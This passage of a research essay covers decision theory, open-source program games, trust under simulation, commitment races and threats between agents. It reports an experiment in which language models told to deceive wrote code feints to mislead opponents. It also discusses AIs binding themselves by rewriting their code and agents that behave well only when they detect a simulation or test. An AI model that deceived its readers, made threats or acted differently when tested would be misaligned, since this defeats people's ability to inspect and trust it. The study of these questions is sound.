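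FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. An unconditional cooperator does not respond to an updateless agent's policy, so the agent has the same reason to prefer PrudentBot as it has to walk off when a driver cannot predict it.

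### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot may search forever. Critch studies a version that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. If *k* is too small, two copies defect. Critch proves that they cooperate whenever *k* is above some threshold. Roughly, his version of Löb's theorem is as follows, where p(k) is a statement about the number k, and f(k) is a length limit that grows fast enough:

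If the system proves, for every k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof fits within the limit because it grows much more slowly than the limit does. A general argument that covers all large values of *k* has a fixed length. Applying it to one value only requires writing that value down, and writing a trillion takes 13 digits. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

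Nobody has worked out the threshold for a realistic proof system. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and notes that a good bound would show how much computation to allow, not just what is possible. Searching is also slow, because a program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) replies that the designer can choose the search order. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A designer who wants others to trust her program can therefore supply the proof with the code, so that they only have to check it, which is much easier than finding it.

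### Programs that behave unexpectedly

Critch and colleagues also study a reversed version of FairBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other if their limit on proof length is large enough, even though the program seems kinder than FairBot and never defects against an opponent that cooperates. The reasoning is the same as before, with A now standing for "both programs defect". A proof of A would make both programs defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

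They also conjectured, but could not prove, that FairBot with a length limit defects against its mirror image while the mirror image cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved this for a proof system in which the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable, so that swapping them throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the symbols also turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The mirror image, which cooperates by default, can therefore be exploited by a program that cooperates with its own kind.

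Even specialists can wrongly predict what a program will do when it reasons about its opponent. Critch and colleagues describe a defensive program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They labelled its game against an unconditional cooperator as easy and answered that both would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that the defensive program defects. Because the opponent never defects, the conditional is true only if the defensive program does not cooperate. A proof that the program will defect would therefore also prove the conditional and make the program defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The program therefore exploits a harmless partner, although it was meant only to pre-empt exploitation.

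Critch and colleagues think human institutions might use the cooperative result. Suppose two companies each have a culture of cooperating once they know the other will, and have thoroughly inspected each other's rules and staff. They could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. The statement is not a contract and adds no penalties, but everyone who reads it can see that the prediction will lead both companies to act as it describes. If two companies cooperate only because they know too little to predict betrayal, becoming more open could make both expect betrayal and therefore betray each other. Critch and colleagues advise such institutions to change their internal policies before opening up. The company example is an analogy, and they leave open whether Löb's theorem has a simpler proof that would match the companies' reasoning more closely.

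### Simulation instead of proof

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the result. If both do this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end. In a 2019 paper, Caspar Oesterheld solves this by having each program cooperate outright with some small probability ε and otherwise simulate its opponent.

With ε at 5%, the chain of simulations stops after 20 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates without simulating its opponent, the one above it copies that, and so on up to the two real programs, which both cooperate. A designer who submits a program that always defects gets 3 in the 5% of games where the opponent cooperates unconditionally and 1 in the rest, or 1.10 on average. This is less than the 2 she would get by cooperating, and with these payoffs the arrangement is stable for any ε below one half.

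*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) concerns whether cooperative programs built on different principles cooperate with each other. The FairBot argument suggests that FairBot, which relies on proofs, and a program that relies on simulation do. If there is a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and the simulating program then either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate. Levine reports that advocates of simulation consider it more robust than the logical method and less "mind-bending". Simulation is also closer to what people do when they imagine how a friend they trust would act.

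### A trust game in which checking costs something

In the games so far, both programs can read each other without effort. In most cases of trust, only the truster needs to read the other, and doing so takes effort. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this with a truster who can give up some of his payoff to simulate the trustee and learn exactly what she will do. The trustee does not know whether he has simulated her.

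Suppose the truster and the trustee both get 0 if he walks away, and 1 if he trusts her and she honours his trust. If she betrays him, he gets −1 and she gets 2. Simulating her lowers his payoff by 0.1, and he then trusts her only if he sees that she will honour his trust. In each cell, the truster's payoff comes first.

| | Trustee honours | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Truster walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
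| Truster trusts without checking | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Truster simulates first | 0.9, 1 | −0.1, 0 |

Without simulation there is no trust, because a trustee who expects the truster to trust her will betray him. With simulation, there is an equilibrium in which both sides randomize. Let b be the probability that the trustee betrays. Trusting without simulating gives the truster (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b, and simulating gives him (1 − b) − 0.1 = 0.9 − b. He is willing to mix the two only if these payoffs are equal, so b = 0.1. Now let s be the probability that he simulates. The trustee gets 1 by honouring and 2(1 − s) by betraying, so she is willing to mix only if s = 0.5. At these probabilities, the truster earns 0.8 on average and the trustee earns 1.

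The same reasoning reproduces the example in Kovařík and colleagues' paper. Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes the whole $150,000. She can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI. The company instructs the AI to defect 7% of the time, which is the $7,000 cost of simulating divided by the $100,000 she would lose. She simulates five times in six, so defecting earns the company an average of $25,000 (one sixth of $150,000), the same as cooperating. Her average gain is $16,250.

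#### Why some betrayal remains

Some betrayal remains because the truster would stop simulating if there were none, just as lenders who have to pay for checks would stop checking if no borrowers defaulted. If simulating reduced the truster's payoff by only a tenth as much, the trustee would betray 1% of the time instead of 10%. The truster would still simulate half the time, because how often he has to check depends on what the trustee gains from betrayal. If simulating reduced his payoff by more than 0.5, he would never do it, and trust would disappear.

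Making the trustee updateless would not remove the remaining betrayal, because the truster checks only often enough to make an updateless trustee indifferent between honouring and betraying. Being trusted gives her V = 2, and honouring that trust reduces her payoff by c = 1. The truster always trusts her if she is going to honour (p = 1) and trusts her half the time if she is going to betray (q = 0.5). The ratio q/p therefore equals 1 − c/V, the threshold at which she is indifferent.

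An updateless *truster* could do better if the trustee could predict his policy. Suppose he simulates her 51% of the time, regardless of what he expects to find. Betraying then gives her 0.98 on average, less than honouring would, so she always honours, and he earns 0.949 instead of 0.8. An ordinary truster can't keep this up, because once she always honours, he would rather skip the simulation and save 0.1. He would have to keep simulating even when it no longer seems worthwhile, just as the hitchhiker has to pay even then.

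Distrust can also persist. If the truster expects her to betray at least 90% of the time, simulating her is not worth 0.1 to him, so he walks away. She then has no reason to become more honest, because he isn't simulating her.

#### Showing a policy at no cost

Suppose the trustee could show her policy without losing any payoff and could not act against it afterwards. The truster would trust her only if her policy was to honour his trust, so she would always honour it, and each would earn 1. He would earn 0.2 more than in the mixed equilibrium, and she would earn the same. On average, 0.05 of his gain would come from no longer running simulations and 0.15 from her no longer betraying him.

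She gains much more if they are stuck in distrust, because her payoff rises from 0 to 1. But making simulation free may not be enough to end the distrust, since a truster who is sure she will betray is indifferent between simulating her and walking away. Kovařík and colleagues show that with even a small subsidy he always simulates. She could offer to pay him 0.11 each time he simulates her. He would make 0.01 by doing so, she would honour his trust, and she would earn 0.89 instead of nothing. A trustworthy agent whom nobody trusts therefore has good reason to pay others to simulate her.

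### What the truster has to be able to see

So far, simulation has revealed exactly what the trustee will do. If she can toss a coin that the truster cannot predict, he may learn only how likely she is to betray him. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) finds that simulation then doesn't help in the basic trust game, where the only equilibrium is for the truster to walk away. With the payoffs above, a trustee who expects him to simulate her will choose the highest chance of betrayal that he would accept, just under one half. Trusting her then gains him almost nothing, which doesn't make up for the 0.1 that simulating her takes off his payoff.

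This also limits what free display can achieve. If the truster could read the trustee's probabilities for free, her best policy would be to betray him about 49% of the time, which would earn her 1.49 and him 0.02. UDT would recommend this policy to a selfish trustee, so a visible policy need not be honest. The truster is better protected if he can also trust her partially and she cannot tell which option he has chosen. In the paper's example, the trustee usually submits a program that cooperates 88.3% of the time, because if it cooperated less often, the truster would switch to partial trust, under which she earns less.

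The truster also has to be sure that the agent he inspects is the agent he will deal with. Kovařík and colleagues point out that someone could hand over fake code, or change it afterwards. Their results require that the trustee cannot tell a simulation from the real encounter. If she can, she could honour his trust in the simulation and betray him in the real encounter.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about such gaps. If each player could replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but acts differently in the actual game, the pure equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game without visible programs. In the prisoner's dilemma this means mutual defection, as in Dai's hidden-code case. Testing a program on sample inputs leaves this kind of gap if the program can distinguish the tests from the actual game. A truster could know a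 great deal about a program and still have no basis for trust, if what he knows would be the same whether or not the program was going to betray him.

Their experiments varied visibility between none and full. They took eight simple programs, including FairBot with a length limit, and let the more successful ones become more common. With fully visible code, every population they simulated ended in complete cooperation. When programs had only probabilities about whom they were facing, better information generally increased cooperation, with some exceptions when information was poor. The result for fully visible code assumes one answer to an unsolved question about proof lengths, which affects two of the pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the fully visible populations still reached complete cooperation.

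Visibility can also do harm. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two people can start a business together and earn 100 each, but one of them must then protect her share with a password. If her partner can easily simulate how she chooses it, he will steal her share. Foreseeing this, she refuses to join. Both would be better off if simulating her were too difficult. A trustee therefore has reason to reveal how she will treat the truster, but not everything else about how she decides.

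### Language models that read each other's programs

Until recently, researchers could study these games only with programs written by people. Language models can now write the programs and read those of their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models can predict what such programs do. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and for 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that act partly at random, which are also the programs that a truster gains least from simulating.

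In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both copies wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the programs then played a ten-round game. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative copies, those told not to deceive or exploit. The deceptive and purely score-maximising copies exploited the cooperative ones somewhat, but the deceptive copies did not substantially outscore their opponents.

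Visible code did not prevent deception. Only the deceptive copies often wrote programs containing feints, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the reader. A feint would not fool FairBot, which acts only on a proof, but a language model forms an impression of the code and can be wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal proofs and leave open whether programs written by language models could meet that standard.

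The results provide little evidence about whether the models cooperated *because* their opponents could read them. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many came to resemble tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In a game with ten rounds and ten stages, models can cooperate to avoid retaliation, which is also a reason to cooperate under CDT. A better test would use a single round and a single stage, and vary whether the opponent could see the code.

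Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if higher scores led to more copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, visible code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it, since a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the pure score-maximisers always took over.

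In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's code, using the scores and any programming errors as feedback. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which players must gather food together. These are useful tests of whether a model can adapt to what it reads, but players in a coordination game want the same outcome, so they have little temptation to betray each other.

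Lin and colleagues chose readable programs because another agent can make little sense of a neural network's millions of numerical parameters. But the language model that writes the program is itself such a network. If the model can replace its program after the truster has read it, the truster must still predict the model. Reading the program gives him a firm basis for trust only if that program will decide whether to honour or betray it.

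## Does the same reasoning justify threats?

The argument for keeping faith recommends paying the driver because people treat someone better when they can predict that he will pay. It doesn't depend on kindness, so a blackmailer can use it too. Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat only costs the blackmailer money or adds to his risk. But if victims can predict what he will do after a refusal, more of them will give in if he carries out his threats than if he bluffs.

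Suppose a threat brings the threatener g if the victim gives in, and costs him k to carry out if she doesn't. Let y be the chance that she gives in to someone whose policy is to punish refusals, and n the chance that she gives in to someone whose policy is to bluff. Punishing is the better policy when

yg − (1 − y)k > ng.

If g is $100, k is $50, y is 80% and n is 30%, punishing is worth $70 on average and bluffing $30. As with trust, this advantage depends on the victim predicting what the threatener will do. A victim who cannot tell the two kinds of threatener apart gives in equally often to both, and then bluffing is better.

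Threats even have an advantage over promises. A trustworthy hitchhiker has to pay every time her policy gets her a ride, but a threatener has to carry out his threat, at a loss to himself, only when a victim refuses to give in.

### Who responds to whom?

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which an AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI $150 million each. After he releases the virus, it stays dormant for a day. He demands $100 million from the AI, and only that payment will stop the crash.

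If the AI follows causal decision theory, it pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI's policy is to refuse, he foresees that releasing the virus would cost him $150 million and bring no payment, so he leaves the AI alone. An updateless AI therefore refuses, and loses nothing. This works even if the researcher predicts imperfectly. If he cares only about his average return, he releases the virus only if he thinks the chance of payment is above 60%.

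Now suppose the researcher releases the virus whatever he expects the AI to do. A policy of refusing then costs the AI $150 million and a policy of paying costs $100 million, so an updateless AI pays. If it is unsure which kind of researcher it faces, it should refuse if the chance that he would release the virus regardless is below two thirds.

The researcher can choose his policy with this in mind. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with the researcher's first.

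| | AI pays only a researcher who would release the virus regardless | AI always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher releases only if he expects payment | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Researcher always releases | +100, −100 | −150, −150 |

If the AI adapts to the researcher's policy, he does best by always releasing the virus. If he adapts to the AI's policy, the AI does best by always refusing. So each wants to fix a policy and have the other adapt to it, but if both fix their policies without knowing about the other's, they both lose $150 million. The rule "choose the policy that looks best by your prior" does not settle who should adapt, because the AI's answer depends on whether, under its prior, the researcher's policy responds to the AI's.

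### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when both sides understand this. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose, even if someone created those options through malice. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they think will give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, since giving in once invites more demands. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, an agent who commits first can largely control what later ones do.

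The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The first to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees her do it. If both throw theirs out at the same moment, they crash.

Commitments can conflict even when both sides mean only to defend themselves. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but by different standards of what counts as bullying. One standard is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing $100, and the second AI has a use for at most $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI $66.67 and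 the second $33.33, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If each AI commits to the standard that favours it, the first demands $66.67 and the second demands $50, which adds up to $116.67. Each then regards the other as a bully, and they end up at war.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who foresee this problem are likely to commit before they know enough to do it well. They would all gain from learning more first, but each gains individually by committing while others can still adapt to its commitment. He thinks the danger is greater for AIs than for people, because an AI could make a lasting and credible commitment by altering its own code. In *The Commitment Races problem*, he writes that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way of binding himself.

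### Committing before thinking

The race depends on more than who acts first in time. Suppose one driver works out on Tuesday that the other will refuse to swerve on Friday, and immediately promises to swerve. She speaks three days before he acts, but she is adapting to his policy, so he committed first in the sense that matters. Kokotajlo describes this in terms of what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses.

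Thinking about an opponent is risky. Even a rough guess about what he will do is a crude simulation of him, and an agent who completes it may find that he is committed to being aggressive, so that giving in looks like her best response. If he could foresee that she would think this through and give in, he had a reason to make the commitment. She might therefore prefer to commit while she still knows little about him. Becoming updateless early amounts to making a great many such commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at the time.

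One proposed defence is not to simulate the other side until you have made your own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), relied on this idea, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days. The author now thinks the proposal might still stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster. This claim is more plausible, because two agents who refuse to think about each other until they have committed can still make commitments that conflict.

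### The prior as a weapon

Martín Soto, who worked with Abram Demski on updateless agents that are uncertain about mathematics, argues that updatelessness only moves the problem of commitment races into the choice of prior.

Suppose a driver in a game of Chicken loses 1 if she swerves while the other dares, loses 10 in a crash, and loses nothing if only the other driver swerves. Two updateless drivers each start out 95% confident that the other will give way to an opponent committed to daring. Committing to dare gives each an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 she expects if the other driver can predict that she would swerve. Both commit and lose 10, although each chose the best policy by her own prior.

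If one of them had been only 85% confident, her expected loss from daring would have been 1.5, so she would have swerved and the more optimistic driver would have won. A prior that underestimates other people's stubbornness therefore does well against a cautious opponent and very badly against an opponent with the same prior. An agent that could choose its prior for its effect on others would want them to know that it was optimistic, as long as it expected them to be cautious.

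Soto sees a general trade-off behind this. Learning helps an agent respond well to its situation, but if others know that its actions depend on a piece of information, they can use that to influence it. Soto argues that the agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit it too. Otherwise, the agent is back to acting on its prior.

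Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent isn't afraid of information. It learns whatever it can and responds as its earlier self would have wanted. It should never need to stay ignorant, unless someone is willing to bear a loss to punish it for knowing something. Soto accepts the correction but thinks the problem remains, because the agent still has to use its prior to decide in advance which information its actions will depend on. Agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions.

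#### Refusing with the right probability

Yudkowsky also has a more specific reply to commitment races. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. One of them demands $6, and the other thinks $5 is fair. The second person should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first person then gets slightly less than $5 on average by demanding $6, so he gains nothing from the demand, however early he commits.

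This rule would also help the two AIs that disagree about how to divide $100. By the first AI's standard, the second is entitled to $33.33, so if the second demands $50, the first accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time. They avoid war, but they lose the whole $100 about a third of the time because their views of what is fair differ, even though both views are honest and defensible.

The rule removes the incentive to make unfair demands only for someone who cares about his average return and adapts to the other person's policy. A person who has already committed to demanding $6 will keep doing so, and both people will sometimes get nothing. One critic in the discussion pointed out that this person may have committed to avoid losing bargaining power, which is also why others commit to resisting him. Given his own prior, the commitment may have looked like a good bet.

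Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, was less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution, even in theory. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, and did not claim to have derived one. His rule is a sensible response to a moderately unfair demand, but it assumes a standard of fairness, which is one of the things the two sides may be racing to set.

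### Changing a commitment without being pushed

One remedy for the risk of committing too early is to let agents revise their commitments when they learn something important. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin develop this idea for an agent that has failed to think of a relevant possibility. The agent's prior omits that possibility entirely, which is worse than giving it an inaccurate probability.

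In their example, Alice plays Chicken with the same payoffs as the drivers above. Her opponent predicts her perfectly, moves first and lets her see his move. If her policy is to swerve whenever he dares, he will dare and she will lose 1. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he will swerve and she will lose nothing. Alice is updateless, so she commits to daring even if he dares, and she expects that he won't.

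Alice does not think of a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever her policy is, until she sees her opponent dare. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores this possibility and crashes. An open-minded one asks what prior she should have started with if she had thought of it, and then follows the best policy by that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because she does not treat her opponent's move as evidence about which kind of predictor he is. Let C be the probability that she now thinks she should have given to his being crazy. Daring has an expected loss of 10C and swerving loses 1, so she swerves if C is above 1/10, as it is if she thinks she should have treated both kinds of predictor as equally likely.

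An ordinary predictor can exploit this. He knows that if he dares, Alice will think of the crazy predictor and give way, so he dares. She loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing against him. Macé and colleagues therefore also define a version that revises its policy only when doing so would not let someone exploit it. That version keeps daring, so it crashes into crazy predictors. If the two kinds of predictor are equally likely, its expected loss is 5.

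Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent of this kind can both follow the policy that is best by its improved prior and avoid exploitation, and they think following the best policy matters more. Readers of *open minded updatelessness*, the LessWrong version, discussed whether being able to revoke a commitment always gives up value. The reply was that the agent loses nothing in expectation, judged by the prior it now believes it should have had. This seems right about what Alice should want, but it does not stop an opponent from shocking her into changing her mind. An open-minded agent may also want to become closed-minded if others would respond better to a simpler and firmer policy, which brings back the race.

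### Gauthier's ban on threats

Gauthier faced a similar problem. He argued for becoming someone who keeps agreements even when doing so leaves them worse off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the same argument does not also favour becoming someone who carries out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Gauthier rules out threats before bargaining begins, and Carlsmith finds two reasons for this in Gauthier's work. One is that a threatener will not follow through when bargaining fails, since that would only make him worse off. Carlsmith finds this odd, because elsewhere Gauthier assumes that people can acquire dispositions to act against their interests. A blackmailer can then acquire a disposition to carry out his threats, just as the hitchhiker can acquire a disposition to pay.

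Carlsmith prefers the other reason, that threats leave both sides worse off when someone carries them out, so rational people might all commit to not making them. Suppose, using the figures from the virus case, that a proportion f of threats fail, costing each side $150 million, and the rest transfer $100 million from the victim to the threatener. Someone equally likely to be in either position loses 150f million dollars on average, so she wants a ban on threats. But someone who knows he will be the threatener expects to gain 100 − 250f million dollars, so he opposes a ban if fewer than 40% of threats fail. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and how strong they are, so many of them would have no reason to accept the ban.

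Gauthier also adopts a principle he calls the Lockean proviso. Roughly, cooperation must not start from a position in which one person has made another worse off, unless he did so to avoid becoming worse off himself. Carlsmith tests this with two men on an island. Big takes all the fruit, then beats Little to make him grow a garden. Big later offers to stop the beatings if Little will work voluntarily. On Carlsmith's reading, Gauthier thinks Little should refuse and hold out for terms set as if the beatings had never happened.

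Carlsmith replies that if Little can commit to refusing Big's offer, Big can also commit to refusing Little's. Little would do better by committing first, but that does not show that Big should give way. Gauthier concedes that when one side has much better technology and would otherwise have no reason to deal, the weaker side should accept worse terms. This is realistic, but it means his argument rules out threats only against people strong enough to resist them.

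### Making collisions less costly

Another approach is to reduce the harm when nobody gives way, without settling who should. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement, made before a game, that leaves every player at least as well off however the game would have gone. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player always does better by swerving, so by default she would never concede.

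The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and to let the slips determine what they do in the real game. Each cell of the table lists the first player's payoff first.

| Choices | Original game | Game with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes in the real game and the first gives her 3 of his 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of crashing and otherwise both swerve, which makes the average result −2 instead of −9.

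They could have tossed a coin to decide who would swerve, but that gives each of them only 3 on average. A player who was sure of winning the original game would expect 5 and refuse the toss. The slips don't change when a player should dare. In both games, she should dare only if she thinks the other's chance of swerving is above five in six, because each player's new payoffs are half the old ones plus 2.5. If the agreement had changed only the crash payoff, raising it to −2, she should have dared whenever she thought that chance was above three in five, and the agreement would have encouraged more collisions.

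Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players can bind themselves jointly and that they never choose an option that is always worse for them than another. They also assume that the players would play the new game as they would have played the original, because the two have the same strategic structure. The players must agree before either makes a commitment that rules the agreement out, so two agents who had already raced to commit could not use it.

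*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) looks at programs that can read each other's code. Each program chooses a default action and, if the result would be wasteful, runs a routine that looks for an outcome better for both players. This aims to guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In ordinary Chicken with the payoffs above, each player would get at least 1 instead of −9. The method requires readable programs and players who expect that offering to renegotiate will not make their opponents more aggressive.

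A surrogate goal is a related protection against blackmail. Suppose a company fears that someone will threaten to burn down its warehouse. It builds a negotiating agent that is as willing to pay to protect an empty shed as to protect the warehouse. A blackmailer can then get the same payment by threatening the shed, and if negotiations fail, the company loses only a shed. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that, unlike a policy of never giving in, this doesn't harm the blackmailer, so he has no reason to resist it. But he must believe that the agent will respond to both threats the same way, and he must be willing to switch targets. Surrogate goals also don't reduce how much he can extort.

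Conditional disclosure addresses threats that fail because one side lacks information. A victim who cannot pay may look just like one who is pretending. She could prove it by opening her accounts, but if the threatener found more money than he expected, he might raise his demand. She might therefore agree to open them only if he first commits not to raise it. This requires that he can bind himself in advance and verify what she shows him. Disclosure doesn't help when both sides already know all the facts and each still expects the other to give way.

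### Is there a line between promises and threats?

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano originally applied his integrity rule to revenge as well as to trust. He was hesitant to retaliate, but he was willing to harm someone at no direct benefit to himself if that person had wronged him expecting no bad consequences for themselves. Six years later, he was mostly unwilling to do this, except against people who had accepted the possibility of retaliation beforehand, for instance by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

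That exception suggests a way to separate acceptable policies from threats. Christiano also wrote that he wanted to be someone others would be "predictably glad to have interacted with". A tenant who loses her deposit may regret leaving it, but she was glad to be able to offer it because it persuaded the landlord to trust her. A blackmail victim has no such reason to be glad to have dealt with the blackmailer.

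A better test is whether the other party is glad that you *have* the policy. Being glad to have been able to *predict* you is not enough, because a victim can be glad of that too. If the researcher is going to release the virus regardless, the AI benefits from knowing this, since it can plan to pay $100 million instead of losing $150 million. But the AI would much prefer a researcher who didn't release viruses, whereas the driver is glad that the hitchhiker's policy is to pay.

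Even this version rules out some policies that seem acceptable. The researcher is not glad that the AI's policy is to refuse, but refusing leaves him no worse off than if they had never met. Perhaps we should instead compare how the other party fares with how he would have fared without any dealings. By this standard, honouring trust leaves the other party better off, refusing blackmail leaves him no worse off, and carrying out a threat leaves him worse off.

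This comparison resembles Gauthier's proviso and has similar difficulties. Carlsmith imagines that the island would have produced twice as much fruit if Big had been alone on it. Big could then argue that by forcing Little to work, he is only making up for the fruit he loses because Little is there. Punishing a thief also leaves the thief worse off than if he and his victim had never met, but most people don't think that makes the punishment wrong.

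UDT itself includes no such test. A selfish updateless agent compares policies only by how much they benefit her, so she will make threats if she expects to gain from them. An agent who rejects such a threat because it would harm the victim is acting on her values, not on UDT.

Promises and threats still differ in practice. The driver wants to know whether the hitchhiker will pay, and he loses nothing by letting his decision depend on her policy. She wants him to know too, so neither has a reason to commit before learning about the other. A blackmail victim, however, has good reason to make her refusal known before the blackmailer settles on his policy, or to become someone who doesn't respond to threats at all. A threatener must therefore expect resistance that a trustworthy person doesn't meet. How much this discourages him depends on how many victims can refuse credibly. In the example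 at the start, where g is $100, k is $50 and bluffing succeeds 30% of the time, punishing stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 53% of victims would give in.

Trust does not entirely prevent a race to commit, because the driver and the hitchhiker still have to agree on a price. Instead of asking for $1,000, the driver could have committed to leaving behind anyone who would not pay $900,000, and the hitchhiker could have committed to paying no more than $100. Leaving her in the desert is not a threat when judged by how she would have fared without him, since she was already stranded there. But if both committed too firmly, she would die there, even though she would have kept any promise she made.

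## Is an agent that keeps faith for this reason trustworthy?

The driver can count on an updateless hitchhiker to pay him. Most philosophers who write about trust think it requires more than counting on someone, but they disagree about what else it requires. An updateless agent meets some of their conditions and fails others. She does worst when the person counting on her has not predicted what she will do.

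### Relying and trusting

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting someone, which means relying on her good will, from relying on her in other ways. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits rather than his good will. A shopper who no longer trusts other customers not to poison the food can still rely on their fear of the security guards, and a blackmailer relies on his victim's reactions without trusting her. Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

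A selfish hitchhiker has neither ill will nor good will towards the driver. She pays because a policy of paying gets her rescued, and she would pay even a driver she despised. By Baier's standard, the driver relies on her without trusting her, much as a customer relies on a shopkeeper's desire for profit. Baier also holds that proper trust should survive when both parties become aware of it. The hitchhiker passes this test, because the driver can learn exactly why she pays and go on picking her up.

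Accurate prediction also reduces the need for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that we would not need to trust people if we had a guarantee that they would come through for us. An updateless agent has her strongest reason to keep faith when the truster can predict her perfectly, in which case he takes no risk by relying on her.

Russell Hardin's account looks more promising for a selfish agent because it bases trust on self-interest. In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, he says that I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which makes it in your interest to take mine into account. He calls this "encapsulated interest". The hitchhiker will never see the driver again, so she doesn't meet the condition as Hardin states it. An agent who does meet it would already honour the trust under causal decision theory (CDT).

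One could stretch the account by considering the hitchhiker's interests before the rescue. She then needs a policy that the driver would welcome, so her interests include his. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to Hardin that also applies to this version. An employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he enjoys having sexual fantasies about them and wants them to stay. He has encapsulated most of their interests in his own, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. They would object to his motive, and tracing it to an earlier time would not make it any better.

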